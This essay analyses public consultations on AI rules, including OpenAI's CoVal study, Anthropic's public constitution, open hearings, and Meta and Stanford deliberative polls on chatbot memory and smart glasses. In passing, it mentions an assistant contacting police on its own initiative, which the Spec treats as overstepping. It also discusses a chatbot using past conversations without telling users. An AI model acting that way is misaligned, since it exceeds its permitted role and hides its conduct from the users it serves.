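The criteria did worse on the original answers, where the full set matched the crowd's order on only 61 per cent of pairs. The model that applied the Spec had 80 per cent agreement with participants. The two figures were calculated differently, so they can't be compared exactly, but it would be surprising if OpenAI's rules reflected the participants' wishes better than the participants' own criteria did. Much of the model's agreement with participants may have come from its earlier training on human preferences, or adding up a checklist may be a crude way to judge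 an answer.

The researchers also scored several models from the GPT-5 family. An internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest, which suggests that participants did not simply want a more obedient chatbot.

### What the four-item summary leaves out

CoVal has a full version, with every usable criterion, and a core version, with up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict. Language models help to merge and select the criteria, and people review the result. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to legally avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version lists nine criteria for this prompt.

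| Criterion, shortened | Mean rating | In the core version |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks of discrimination | Positive | Kept |
| Avoid endorsing sexist stereotypes | Positive | Kept, as an instruction to challenge them |
| Point out the business advantages of women leaders | Positive | Kept |
| Give examples of successful women leaders | Positive | Dropped |
| State a clear moral objection | Positive | Dropped |
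| Keep a neutral tone, without scolding | Positive | Dropped |
| Help as long as the advice stays within the law | Negative | Dropped |
| Encourage job advertisements for men only | Negative | Kept, as a prohibition |
| Tell the manager to pay men more | Negative | Dropped |

Raters favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone. Reconciling the two is the hardest part of answering this manager. The four remaining items in the core version mention neither, so a developer who read only those wouldn't know the issue had come up.

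Dropping the criterion about lawful help has a worse effect. That criterion's negative rating means the model shouldn't help the manager even within the law, but the core version rules out only men-only advertisements and their "coded equivalents". An answer could warn about lawsuits, dispute the stereotype, praise the business case for women leaders, and then explain how to turn women down at interview. Such an answer would arguably meet all four criteria.

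The core version also omits two conflicting criteria for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and the other is that it should include Islamic context.

The core version still predicted the new rankings as well as the full one, correctly ordering 76 per cent of pairs, against 75 per cent for the full version. The missing criteria evidently had little effect on which of three similar answers people liked best, but they matter far more to someone drafting a rule, who needs to know where people disagree.

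### A constitution from public votes

Participants in the OpenAI study reacted to answers that the company had prepared. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier exercise in which the public proposed the rules. The exercise used Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a model to follow it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, used the public's proposals to write a second constitution and compare it with Anthropic's own.

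The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, for which the survey company had no usable data. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the screen may have excluded a large part of the public. The researchers assumed the screen would not bias the sample too much.

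Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 example statements and required each person to cast 30 votes before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained, averaging fewer than 140 votes each.

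In 2023, the moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Newer models can send emails and operate other software, so developers now have to decide whether a model should report illegal activity. One example in the October 2025 Model Spec treats an assistant that contacts the police on its own initiative as overstepping.

To select the rules, the researchers did not simply count votes. Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and in this case it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score of a statement s, called its group-aware consensus (GAC), is the product of its approval rates in the two groups:

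GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller group agree with a statement. Its overall support is about 80 per cent, but its score is only 0.475. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two would be easier to compare. A longer or shorter list would have reflected the votes equally well.

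*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the approval rates keeps the larger voting group from overriding the smaller one, but it doesn't protect minorities within each group. If wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of both groups, their unanimous opposition can lower a statement's score only from 1 to 0.96.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. The lower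 bias therefore can't be attributed to any particular rule the public proposed.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic has since rewritten the constitution, and Mowshowitz describes the current version as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Short rules from a public vote are harder to fit into such a document.

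The Collective Intelligence Project went on to run Global Dialogues, a series of consultations that each involve about a thousand people from dozens of countries. Participants use a platform called Remesh to answer open questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. An international sample suits a chatbot with users everywhere better than a sample of Americans, but the project cautions that its participants do not fully represent the world's population. People without internet access can't take part, for instance. Results for individual countries are even less reliable, because a thousand people spread evenly over 60 countries would mean 17 per country, and a percentage based on 17 people has a random error of about 24 points either way.

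### Judging answers one at a time

The main objection to OpenAI's study, which OpenAI concedes, is that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. OpenAI gives the example that people could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

The concession goes slightly too far. Participants who ranked the four answers to the hiring prompt had to choose between helping the manager and protecting the women who might apply, and between bluntness and tact. Those are conflicts of values. Participants could see what each choice looked like in practice, but not what happens when a model gives the same kind of answer to millions of people.

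This matters most for tailored political content. In an example from the October 2025 Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for a certain candidate and asks the model to change his view. The request seems harmless, and arguments fitted to his life would probably help him most. Under the Spec, the model should give general arguments instead, because otherwise people could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Someone ranking four replies to this father has little reason to think of that risk, so support for tailored answers in the study is weak evidence that the public would accept mass political targeting. The objection is much weaker where the consequences stay mostly within the conversation, as when a model admits that it is unsure.

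The proposals that OpenAI refused or deferred are hard to interpret for the same reason. The company weighed large-scale risks that participants had not considered, so nobody knows whether informed participants would have agreed with it. OpenAI also never showed participants the final wording of the proposals, though it could evidently reach them again, since 685 returned for the CoVal test. A follow-up could explain the large-scale risks to a random half of the participants and compare their rankings with the other half's. Company-sponsored deliberative polls go further by letting people discuss such risks before they answer.

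The objection applies more to voting on separate statements than to ranking answers. The organisers' example statements on Polis included one against censorship, even of offensive content, and another against racist or sexist output. A participant could agree with both without saying which should take priority, and a constitution that contained both would leave the model to resolve the conflict.

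The choice of prompts limits these studies as much as the isolation does. According to Hitzig and colleagues, OpenAI's prompts drew on twelve parts of the February 2025 Spec, from fairness to erotica, none of them about a chatbot's memory. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 edition has a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should avoid giving away private information and, when possible, work what it knows into its answers "silently or naturally". That comes close to allowing a chatbot to use past conversations without telling the user.

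OpenAI could put this rule to the public with its existing method. The prompt would be the penicillin-allergic user's question about a new prescription. One answer would use the old conversation silently, another would use it and say where the information came from, a third would ask permission first, and the last would ignore the old conversation. To test silent use as a general rule, OpenAI would also need prompts where the user would not welcome the use of an old conversation. The method would help little with the catastrophe question, because a sample conversation looks the same whether the model has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster.

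## Town halls, hearings and open calls for comment

People can raise any concern at a town hall or hearing, or in a written comment, whereas participants in OpenAI's study judged prompts the company had chosen and could not raise other subjects. But organisers have little control over who takes part, so it is risky to treat the results as public opinion.

### The Harvard event of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard University on whether advanced AI could end humanity. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human values. The audience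 asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey that the audience answered before and after the event. The results cover the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability bands, and the median rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent.

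The 20-point jump in the median overstates the change. Six in ten people chose the same band both times, and the average estimate rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A median calculated from bands can move only in whole bands, so it jumped once enough people's estimates had passed 60 per cent.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
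|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. The groups started with similar estimates, so the differences between them arose during the event. The downward shift among experts comes from only two people. Attendees also rated their own familiarity, and only afterwards, when an hour of argument might have changed how much they thought they had known.

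The survey had no control group. Outside news probably doesn't explain the shift, since the two surveys were only about an hour apart. But the results can't show how much of the shift came from Soares's arguments, the counterarguments, or a wish to give the answer others in the room seemed to expect. A useful comparison would be a second audience that heard a speaker who thinks the risk is small. If estimates there fell by as much as they rose at Harvard, that would be stronger evidence of how speakers influence audiences than of how risky AI is.

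Self-selection is a bigger problem. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The event raised agreement to 96 per cent. In a 2023 poll of US voters, 70 per cent agreed with the same sentence, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40 per cent did. The high agreement at the event was apparently due far more to who came than to what they heard, although some of the gap between the audience and the earlier surveys may reflect a change in opinion since then.

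Even a representative audience would not have supplied a risk tolerance, because nobody asked the attendees what likelihood of catastrophe they would accept.

### Who speaks at local hearings

Studies of attendance at housing meetings are much larger. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) coded thousands of instances of residents speaking about housing development from the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings, then looked the speakers up in a voter file. Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male, homeowners and long-term residents, and to vote in local elections.

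Sullivan reports in *Public Participation* that the hearing minutes came from 97 towns and cities around Boston between 2015 and 2017. Nearly two-thirds of the people at these hearings opposed new housing, even in communities that had shown strong support for affordable housing statewide. A planning board that treated the hearing as a measure of local opinion would often have been wrong.

The people who would have moved into the new homes were mostly absent, because many did not live in the town yet. Hearings on AI similarly miss people who would benefit later. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator has a reason to speak, but a patient who will one day need a drug that AI helps to discover doesn't know it yet, and so will not come to ask for faster development.

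### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

Britain tried several consultation formats on one technology in 2003, when the government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The government set up an independent steering board to run GM Nation?, a national debate. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the debate's official aim, to inform the government about the "nature and spectrum" of the public's views. An open debate can map the range of views without showing how many people hold each one.

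According to an Open University programme, the board thought the government's original plan for the GM public debate completely inappropriate and had to fight for a doubled budget and more time. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, says in the same programme that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee examined the funding and publicity in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) and judged the exercise an innovative attempt.

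Six regional debates came first, in June. The government did not advertise them, and the campaign group Greenpeace says in *The GM public debate* (2003) that its supporters were among the few who attended. Local groups then held between 400 and 700 further meetings. They received booklets to start the discussion and a video, which most of them ignored because it was dull, according to Open University teaching material. Participants sent in about 37,000 feedback forms.

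Participants who filled in the forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM. More than half said that Britain should never introduce GM crops under any circumstances, and only 2 per cent would happily eat GM food. These figures come from a news report reproduced by the campaign site GMWatch as *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a headline that generalises from the participants to the whole country. The board drew seven messages from the debate, including general unease about GM, widespread mistrust of the government and the companies involved, and a wish for more research (FoodNavigator, *GM Nation?*, 2003).

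The team that evaluated the debate could check the headline result against a separate population survey, which it had commissioned from the polling company MORI as soon as the debate ended. In that survey, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent were undecided, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The two exercises worded their questions differently, which probably makes the gap between their results look smaller than it is. People who would rule out GM crops forever are a subset of those who oppose them, so presumably fewer than 36 per cent of the population would have said "never".

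The survey did confirm part of the board's report. Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, says in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* that it found the same widespread concern about risk and demand for independent regulation. Outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated. The open meetings therefore identified what worried people but probably exaggerated how many wanted a ban.

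The board also recruited ten small groups, excluding anyone with significant prior knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate. The board concluded that people become more sceptical as they learn more, as Times Higher Education reported in *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. The feedback forms can't support that conclusion, because people who already disliked GM crops had more reason both to read about them and to fill in a form. The ten groups are better evidence because the same people answered before and after learning more, but there were few groups and no control group.

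The government replied in March 2004 that it saw no scientific case for a blanket ban and would judge each crop separately. It approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape tested alongside it, because the maize had done better in field trials of the crops' effects on farmland wildlife. Bayer, the company behind the maize, dropped it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The government had answered the participants who wanted no GM crops at all but refused their request, and it is difficult to trace any part of the crop decisions to the debate.

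### Engaged California

California's 2026 consultation on AI also combined an open stage with one for selected participants. It ran on Engaged California, a state programme for consulting residents online. In the open stage, the state invited every resident to fill in a questionnaire between 7 May and 2 July, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) reports that the questionnaire asked people which industry they worked in, how AI might affect their workplace and what lawmakers should do about it. It also collected their age, gender, race and ethnicity.

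Respondents could then volunteer for small online discussions with a facilitator. The state planned to choose among the volunteers by lottery and to make the groups reflect California's workforce. The governor's announcement distinguishes the programme from a town hall, but its director, Jeffery Marino, calls it "a modern town hall" in the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. The first stage was designed as an open call for comments, and the second as a lottery among people who had answered that call and were probably more interested in AI than most Californians.

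More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*, which is roughly one Californian in 14,000. The state published its report in October. Three themes drew the strongest support, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026):

- making AI companies answer for the harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
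- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely

The questionnaire was about work, but none of these themes is mainly about jobs. A survey with a fixed list of worries about employment would have missed the second theme.

The themes are too general to settle a case. "Accountable for harm" could mean that a company pays whenever its model injures someone, or only when it was careless, and a legislator has to pick one. Some individual comments were more specific. One participant wanted developers to test models for bias before release, which a regulator could turn into a rule.

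The volunteers' general wish for rules seems close to that of the rest of the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose California office helps to run the programme, surveyed 1,601 adult Californians. Majorities put safety ahead of innovation and wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems. Carnegie didn't ask people to rank the same themes, so the survey can't show whether Californians at large would have ranked data centres as high.

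An executive order of 21 May told state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", so an agency can set a finding aside by deciding that incorporating it isn't practicable.

### How officials summarise thousands of comments

Canada ran a much larger open call in October 2025 to prepare a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations responded within 30 days, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). The department asked 26 questions and received about 64,600 answers, an average of about six per participant.

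Individuals made up 83 per cent of the respondents. Among the 1,860 who named a sector, 35 per cent worked in information technology. Of the 3,146 who gave their age, 72 per cent were between 25 and 54 and 5 per cent were 65 or over, so the older residents who dominate housing hearings barely appeared. The groups a consultation over-represents evidently depend on its subject. Nearly three-quarters of participants did not give their age, so nobody can reweight the answers to match the population.

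Civil society groups boycotted the consultation and set up a rival one, as the law scholar Teresa Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. They objected to the short deadline, the make-up of a parallel expert task force, and survey questions they considered biased. Critics of a policy are usually the people most likely to answer an open call, but many of the most organised ones did not answer this one.

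The department processed the answers with survey software and language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models sorted the answers into themes and sub-themes. Staff checked the results at several stages and aimed to have at least 90 per cent of answers categorised correctly. Some wording in the official summary came directly from the models' output.

A 90 per cent success rate would still allow about 6,500 misfiled answers. That many errors would hardly affect a theme that thousands of people raised, but they could easily hide a harm that only fifty people described, which may be the most valuable finding in the collection. The department did take outside advice on how to find minority opinions.

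The summary also gives no figures for how many people held each view, so the technology news site BetaKit counted keywords in the published answers. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that words about economic benefits appear in 35.6 per cent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 per cent. BetaKit read this as a divided public, but a keyword doesn't show which side a writer is on. "Ethical rules will ruin us" and "we need ethical rules" both count as mentions of ethics. The questions may also have prompted some of the words, since one asked how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded".

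The most interesting theme BetaKit found was environmental harm, which appeared in 27 per cent of entries although none of the 26 questions asked about it. The figure may be too high, because "environment" is also a business word and one question asked about the "business enabling environment". But the official summary also reports worries about data centres' use of energy and water. Californians raised the same subject when asked about work, so the concern is probably not limited to one consultation.

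Scassa found that the Canadian summary became milder towards the end. Its early pages report calls for "strict regulation" and penalties, while its conclusion refers to "regulatory clarity", certification and audits. Scassa calls this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading anyway. Officials can soften a summary just as easily without a technical system, but using one can make the result look objective. Scassa also credits the department for publishing the raw answers, without which neither BetaKit nor anyone else could have checked its work.

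Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, drew about 11,500 responses. The government promised that a person would read every one without the help of AI, and about 80 officials did so, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). The consultation offered four options, which made the answers easy to count. Of those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to obtain a licence in all cases. Only 3 per cent chose the government's preference, which was to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner had opted out.

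Those respondents were not representative, however carefully their responses were read. More than 3,000 responses used templates written by interested organisations, and Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a well-coordinated campaign by high-profile rights holders. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two options that would allow training without a licence. The 88 per cent therefore shows that creators were united and well organised, but the consultation can't show what the British public thinks about training on copyrighted work.

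### What open formats do well

The same campaign also shows why governments need open formats. If a rule would badly hurt one adult in 500, a survey of 1,000 people would include about two of them, too few to notice. A citizens' assembly of 90 would include none of them five times out of six. An open call can reach hundreds of them, and they can explain in detail how the rule would affect their work. Anyone may respond, but in practice the call excludes people who never hear about it or can't spare the time, which is why a 30-day deadline matters.

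Turnout also indicates how strongly people feel, because attending a meeting takes an evening. Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes formally model this in a housing dispute, where a developer proposes a project of some size and residents may oppose it. In their model, the developer can learn enough about the opponents from even an unrepresentative meeting to find an efficient compromise. An AI company that wants to know whether a new feature will provoke strong opposition is in a similar position. An opinion survey counts mild dislike and furious objection equally unless it measures intensity, and even then answering "strongly disagree" takes no more effort than any other answer.

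This signal weakens when taking part takes little effort. Signing a template letter takes a minute, so 3,000 signed letters show less commitment than 3,000 people attending a town hall. Officials can still recognise copies of a template, but they will find it much harder to spot a campaign in which a language model writes a different letter for every supporter.

Formal hearings also let participants challenge experts on the record, as objectors did at the long British inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the 1980s. None of these formats produces a limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe. Ten thousand letters demanding zero risk would show that ten thousand people feel strongly, and the other side could send as many.

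Open formats are more useful for the chatbot question. A company that asked for comments on chatbots using past conversations without saying so might hear from someone who shares a computer with a violent partner and once asked the chatbot how to find a refuge. If the chatbot drew on that conversation while the partner was typing, that person could be in danger, and a notice explaining where the information came from could increase the danger. A single comment is enough to reveal this problem, which does not appear in the penicillin example. The company could then add the case to the prompts that a representative sample judges.

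## Deliberative polls with control groups

A deliberative poll aims to show what the whole public would think under good conditions, according to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*. For example, it is designed to estimate how many people would still want a chatbot to remember them after hearing about the danger to someone who shares a computer with a violent partner. A comment from one person in that situation can reveal the danger but can't provide the estimate. The best-designed polls also survey a control group of people who answer the same questions at the same times but never join the discussion.

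Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run or helped run most of the AI polls discussed below, several of them with Meta. The lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a Taiwanese poll on using AI to improve the integrity of information.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

On the last weekend of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should treat their users. Meta organised this Community Forum with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so the opinions are partly out of date. The data are still unusually valuable because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports average ratings for both participants and controls, before and after the event.

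The agenda contained 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials. Participants met by video in 166 groups of about ten. Software moderated the discussions by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet members and intervening when someone was uncivil. Each group wrote questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. The advisory committee supplied many of these experts. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

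### Whether the participants represented the public

Chang and colleagues call the results "generalizable to the general population" of each country because they weighted the participants to match that population. The recruitment figures are reason to doubt that the results generalize.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 |
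| Interested in taking part | 38% | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 |
| Took part, as a share of those invited | 32% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Controls who finished, as a share of those assigned | 77% | 81% | 78% | 61% |
| Proposals on which the two groups differed at the start, out of 36 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, and a third of them were interested in taking part. Only 39 per cent of those invited did so. At those rates, inviting everyone who was interested would have brought in about 13 of every 100 people interviewed. Everyone interviewed had already chosen to join YouGov's online panel, which most people never do.

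The weights matched the participants to the population on age, gender and education, and in the United States also on race, but they couldn't correct for an interest in AI. About 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the discussions, whereas only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT seven months earlier. The participants were probably more familiar with the technology than the general population, although chatbots spread quickly during those months and some people tried one because of the invitation.

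The controls were volunteers too, because the organisers assigned some of the people who had expressed interest to the forum and others to the control group. This makes the comparison fairer, since both groups contain people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots, but it doesn't make either group resemble the population. Chang and colleagues treat the groups' similar starting opinions as a check on "attitudinal representativeness", but the similarity shows only that two sets of volunteers began with similar views. A better check would compare the volunteers with the 10,868 people who were not interested, if YouGov asked them the same questions.

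Dropout could also have made the two groups different. Filling in a second questionnaire takes minutes, and 74 per cent of controls did it. Attending the forum took much of a weekend, so the people who completed it were more committed. This seems to have had little effect in three of the countries. At the start, the groups differed significantly on three of the 36 proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two such differences per country at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

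Germany's 13 differences are far too many to be due to chance. The German participants began with more cautious views than the controls about romantic use of chatbots, chatbots that appear human without telling the user, and the use of people's online activity. Dropout alone is unlikely to explain them, because Spain had almost the same completion rates and only two differences. Chang and colleagues don't say that they assigned volunteers at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They consider the German gaps small in substance, but the largest, 1.1 points on the ten-point scale, is larger than any effect they attribute to the forum in Germany.

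### Subtracting the control group's change

One proposal would let chatbots use past conversations to improve the user's experience without informing the user. American participants rated it 5.11 on average before the forum and 4.15 afterwards. The American controls, who did not attend, also lowered their average rating, from 5.14 to 4.77. Without a control group, the participants' whole fall of 0.97 points (the published figures are rounded) would have been attributed to the forum. News about AI might explain the drop among the controls, or they may have thought about the question after the first survey.

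The difference-in-differences method subtracts the controls' change from the participants' change:

net change = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For the American groups, this gives −0.97 − (−0.37), or about −0.6 (Chang and colleagues report −0.595). The fall among people who did not take part was nearly two-fifths as large as the fall among participants.

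| Use of past conversations without informing the user | Participants' change | Controls' change | Net change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 | Yes |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 | No |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 | Yes |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 | Yes |

German participants' support for another proposal, that chatbots should seem as human as possible even if the user is not informed, fell by 0.69 points, which is highly significant on its own. Support in the German control group also fell, by 0.50 points, so the net drop was only 0.19, well within the range of chance.

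The method assumes that without the forum, participants' opinions would have changed as the controls' did. That assumption is weaker if participants follow AI news more closely than the controls do. Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' also reduces precision, because both groups contribute random error. American participants' support for the same proposal on human-like chatbots fell by 0.54 points and the controls' by 0.12. The net fall of 0.42 isn't statistically significant, but it could still be real.

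### How many of the changes are real

If the forum had no effect, about 1.8 net changes per country would still be significant at the 5 per cent level. Chang and colleagues found seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. The total of 30, against about seven expected by chance, is good evidence that the forum changed some opinions.

The American total of four significant results is weak evidence by itself. If the proposals were unrelated, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in ten, and related proposals make such clusters more likely. The finding on past conversations is more convincing than the other three because it is significant at the stricter 1 per cent level and opinion moved in the same direction in every country.

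Several of Germany's eight effects are doubtful for a different reason. Chance differences between groups tend to shrink when researchers measure them again, a pattern called regression to the mean. Five of the eight effects concern proposals on which participants and controls differed at the start, and in all five cases the gap then narrowed. The largest effect, 1.01 points, concerned chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' support began 0.7 points below the controls'. It then rose by about 0.5 points while the controls' support fell by about 0.5, so about half of the effect comes from a change among people who did not deliberate.

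Brazil's result on past conversations doesn't have this problem, because Brazilian participants began more opposed than the controls and became even more opposed, so the gap widened.

The discussion groups introduce another source of error. The published significance tests treat each person as independent, but ten people who hear the same persuasive member may all change their minds together. If only 5 per cent of the variation in opinion change came from differences between groups, the 393 Americans would provide about as much information as 280 independent people. Some of the borderline results would probably no longer be significant under a test that allowed for this.

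### A clear rule and a divided vote

The forum asked about three versions of a chatbot's memory, and the answers amount to a rule.

| In favour after the forum | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use them if the user is informed | 78% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |

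Large majorities in four separately recruited samples agreed that a chatbot may remember users if it tells them and lets them delete the record. This is better evidence of repeatability than most consultations offer.

A conventional survey would have found support for the same rule, since between 67 and 78 per cent of participants already supported it before the forum. Deliberation changed opinion more on chatbots' silent use of old conversations. Americans favoured it by 44 to 36 per cent before the forum and opposed it by 52 to 34 per cent afterwards. Opinion in Spain also reversed, from 45–36 in favour to 47–38 against. A company that had relied on the first survey could have reported that the public leaned towards allowing silent use.

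People changing sides account for only part of this reversal. The share of Americans who answered "do not know" fell from 10 to 4 per cent, and the control group's ratings show that some of the movement would have happened without deliberation. A third of the American participants still supported silent use after hearing the case against it.

The rule doesn't define "informed," which could mean a line in the terms of service, a setting shown once, or a notice each time the chatbot draws on an old conversation. The forum asked how often a chatbot should make a different disclosure, that it is a bot, and no option won a majority anywhere.

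| How often a chatbot should say it is a bot | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every answer | 27% | 12% | 6% | 19% |
| Periodically | 22% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| When the user first registers | 43% | 49% | 45% | 39% |
| Unnecessary | 4% | 3% | 5% | 3% |

More than nine in ten participants in each country wanted to be told at least once, so a developer can treat a notice at registration as a minimum that nearly everyone accepts. Participants were divided on whether one notice was enough. In the United States, 56 per cent wanted more, compared with just under half in the other three countries.

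People might divide similarly over notices about memory. If users must be told during the conversation that memory is being used, the forum's rule would forbid the silent use that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec nearly allows, but the rule might permit it if a clear setting seen once is enough.

A later forum came closer to answering this. In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford lab brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. There was also a control group of about 1,000. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, participants preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than having memory on by default or being asked for permission only once. They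 also favoured reminders. This suggests that a notice at registration is not enough, at least in those five countries.

### Smart glasses

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held forums in the United States and India on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The lab (2026) reports the results for 319 American participants.

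| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to record | 18% | 16% | −0.76 |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 41% | 46% | +0.04 |
| The user controls processing and recording | 73% | 86% | +0.65 |
| Workplaces and schools set the rules on their premises | 63% | 80% | +1.30 |
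| No rules govern use in public | 36% | 24% | −1.04 |

The table shows how much participants' ratings changed, without subtracting any change in the control group. The lab compares the two groups' opinions before the event, but the report doesn't give the control group's later ratings. As a rough guide, no control group in the 2023 data moved by more than 0.58 points on any of the 36 proposals in any of the four countries. A rise of 1.30 is therefore unlikely to be mostly change that would have happened without the event. This is less certain for the 0.65 rise for user control.

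The answers about public places are hard to turn into a rule. After the discussions, 68 per cent wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms. But 65 per cent opposed having no rules, and only 39 per cent wanted governments to make them. Participants apparently wanted some rule that neither the state nor the company writes, but their answers leave unclear how it would apply when a bystander objects to being filmed.

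Indian participants differed on this point, slightly preferring that governments set the rules for public spaces, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. User control over recording had the most support in both countries. A company could reasonably give users that control in both markets but would have to handle public use separately in each country.

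### Colorado's AI Act and the use of AI by governments

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran another poll, this time on proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which concerns algorithms that help make decisions about individuals in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado.

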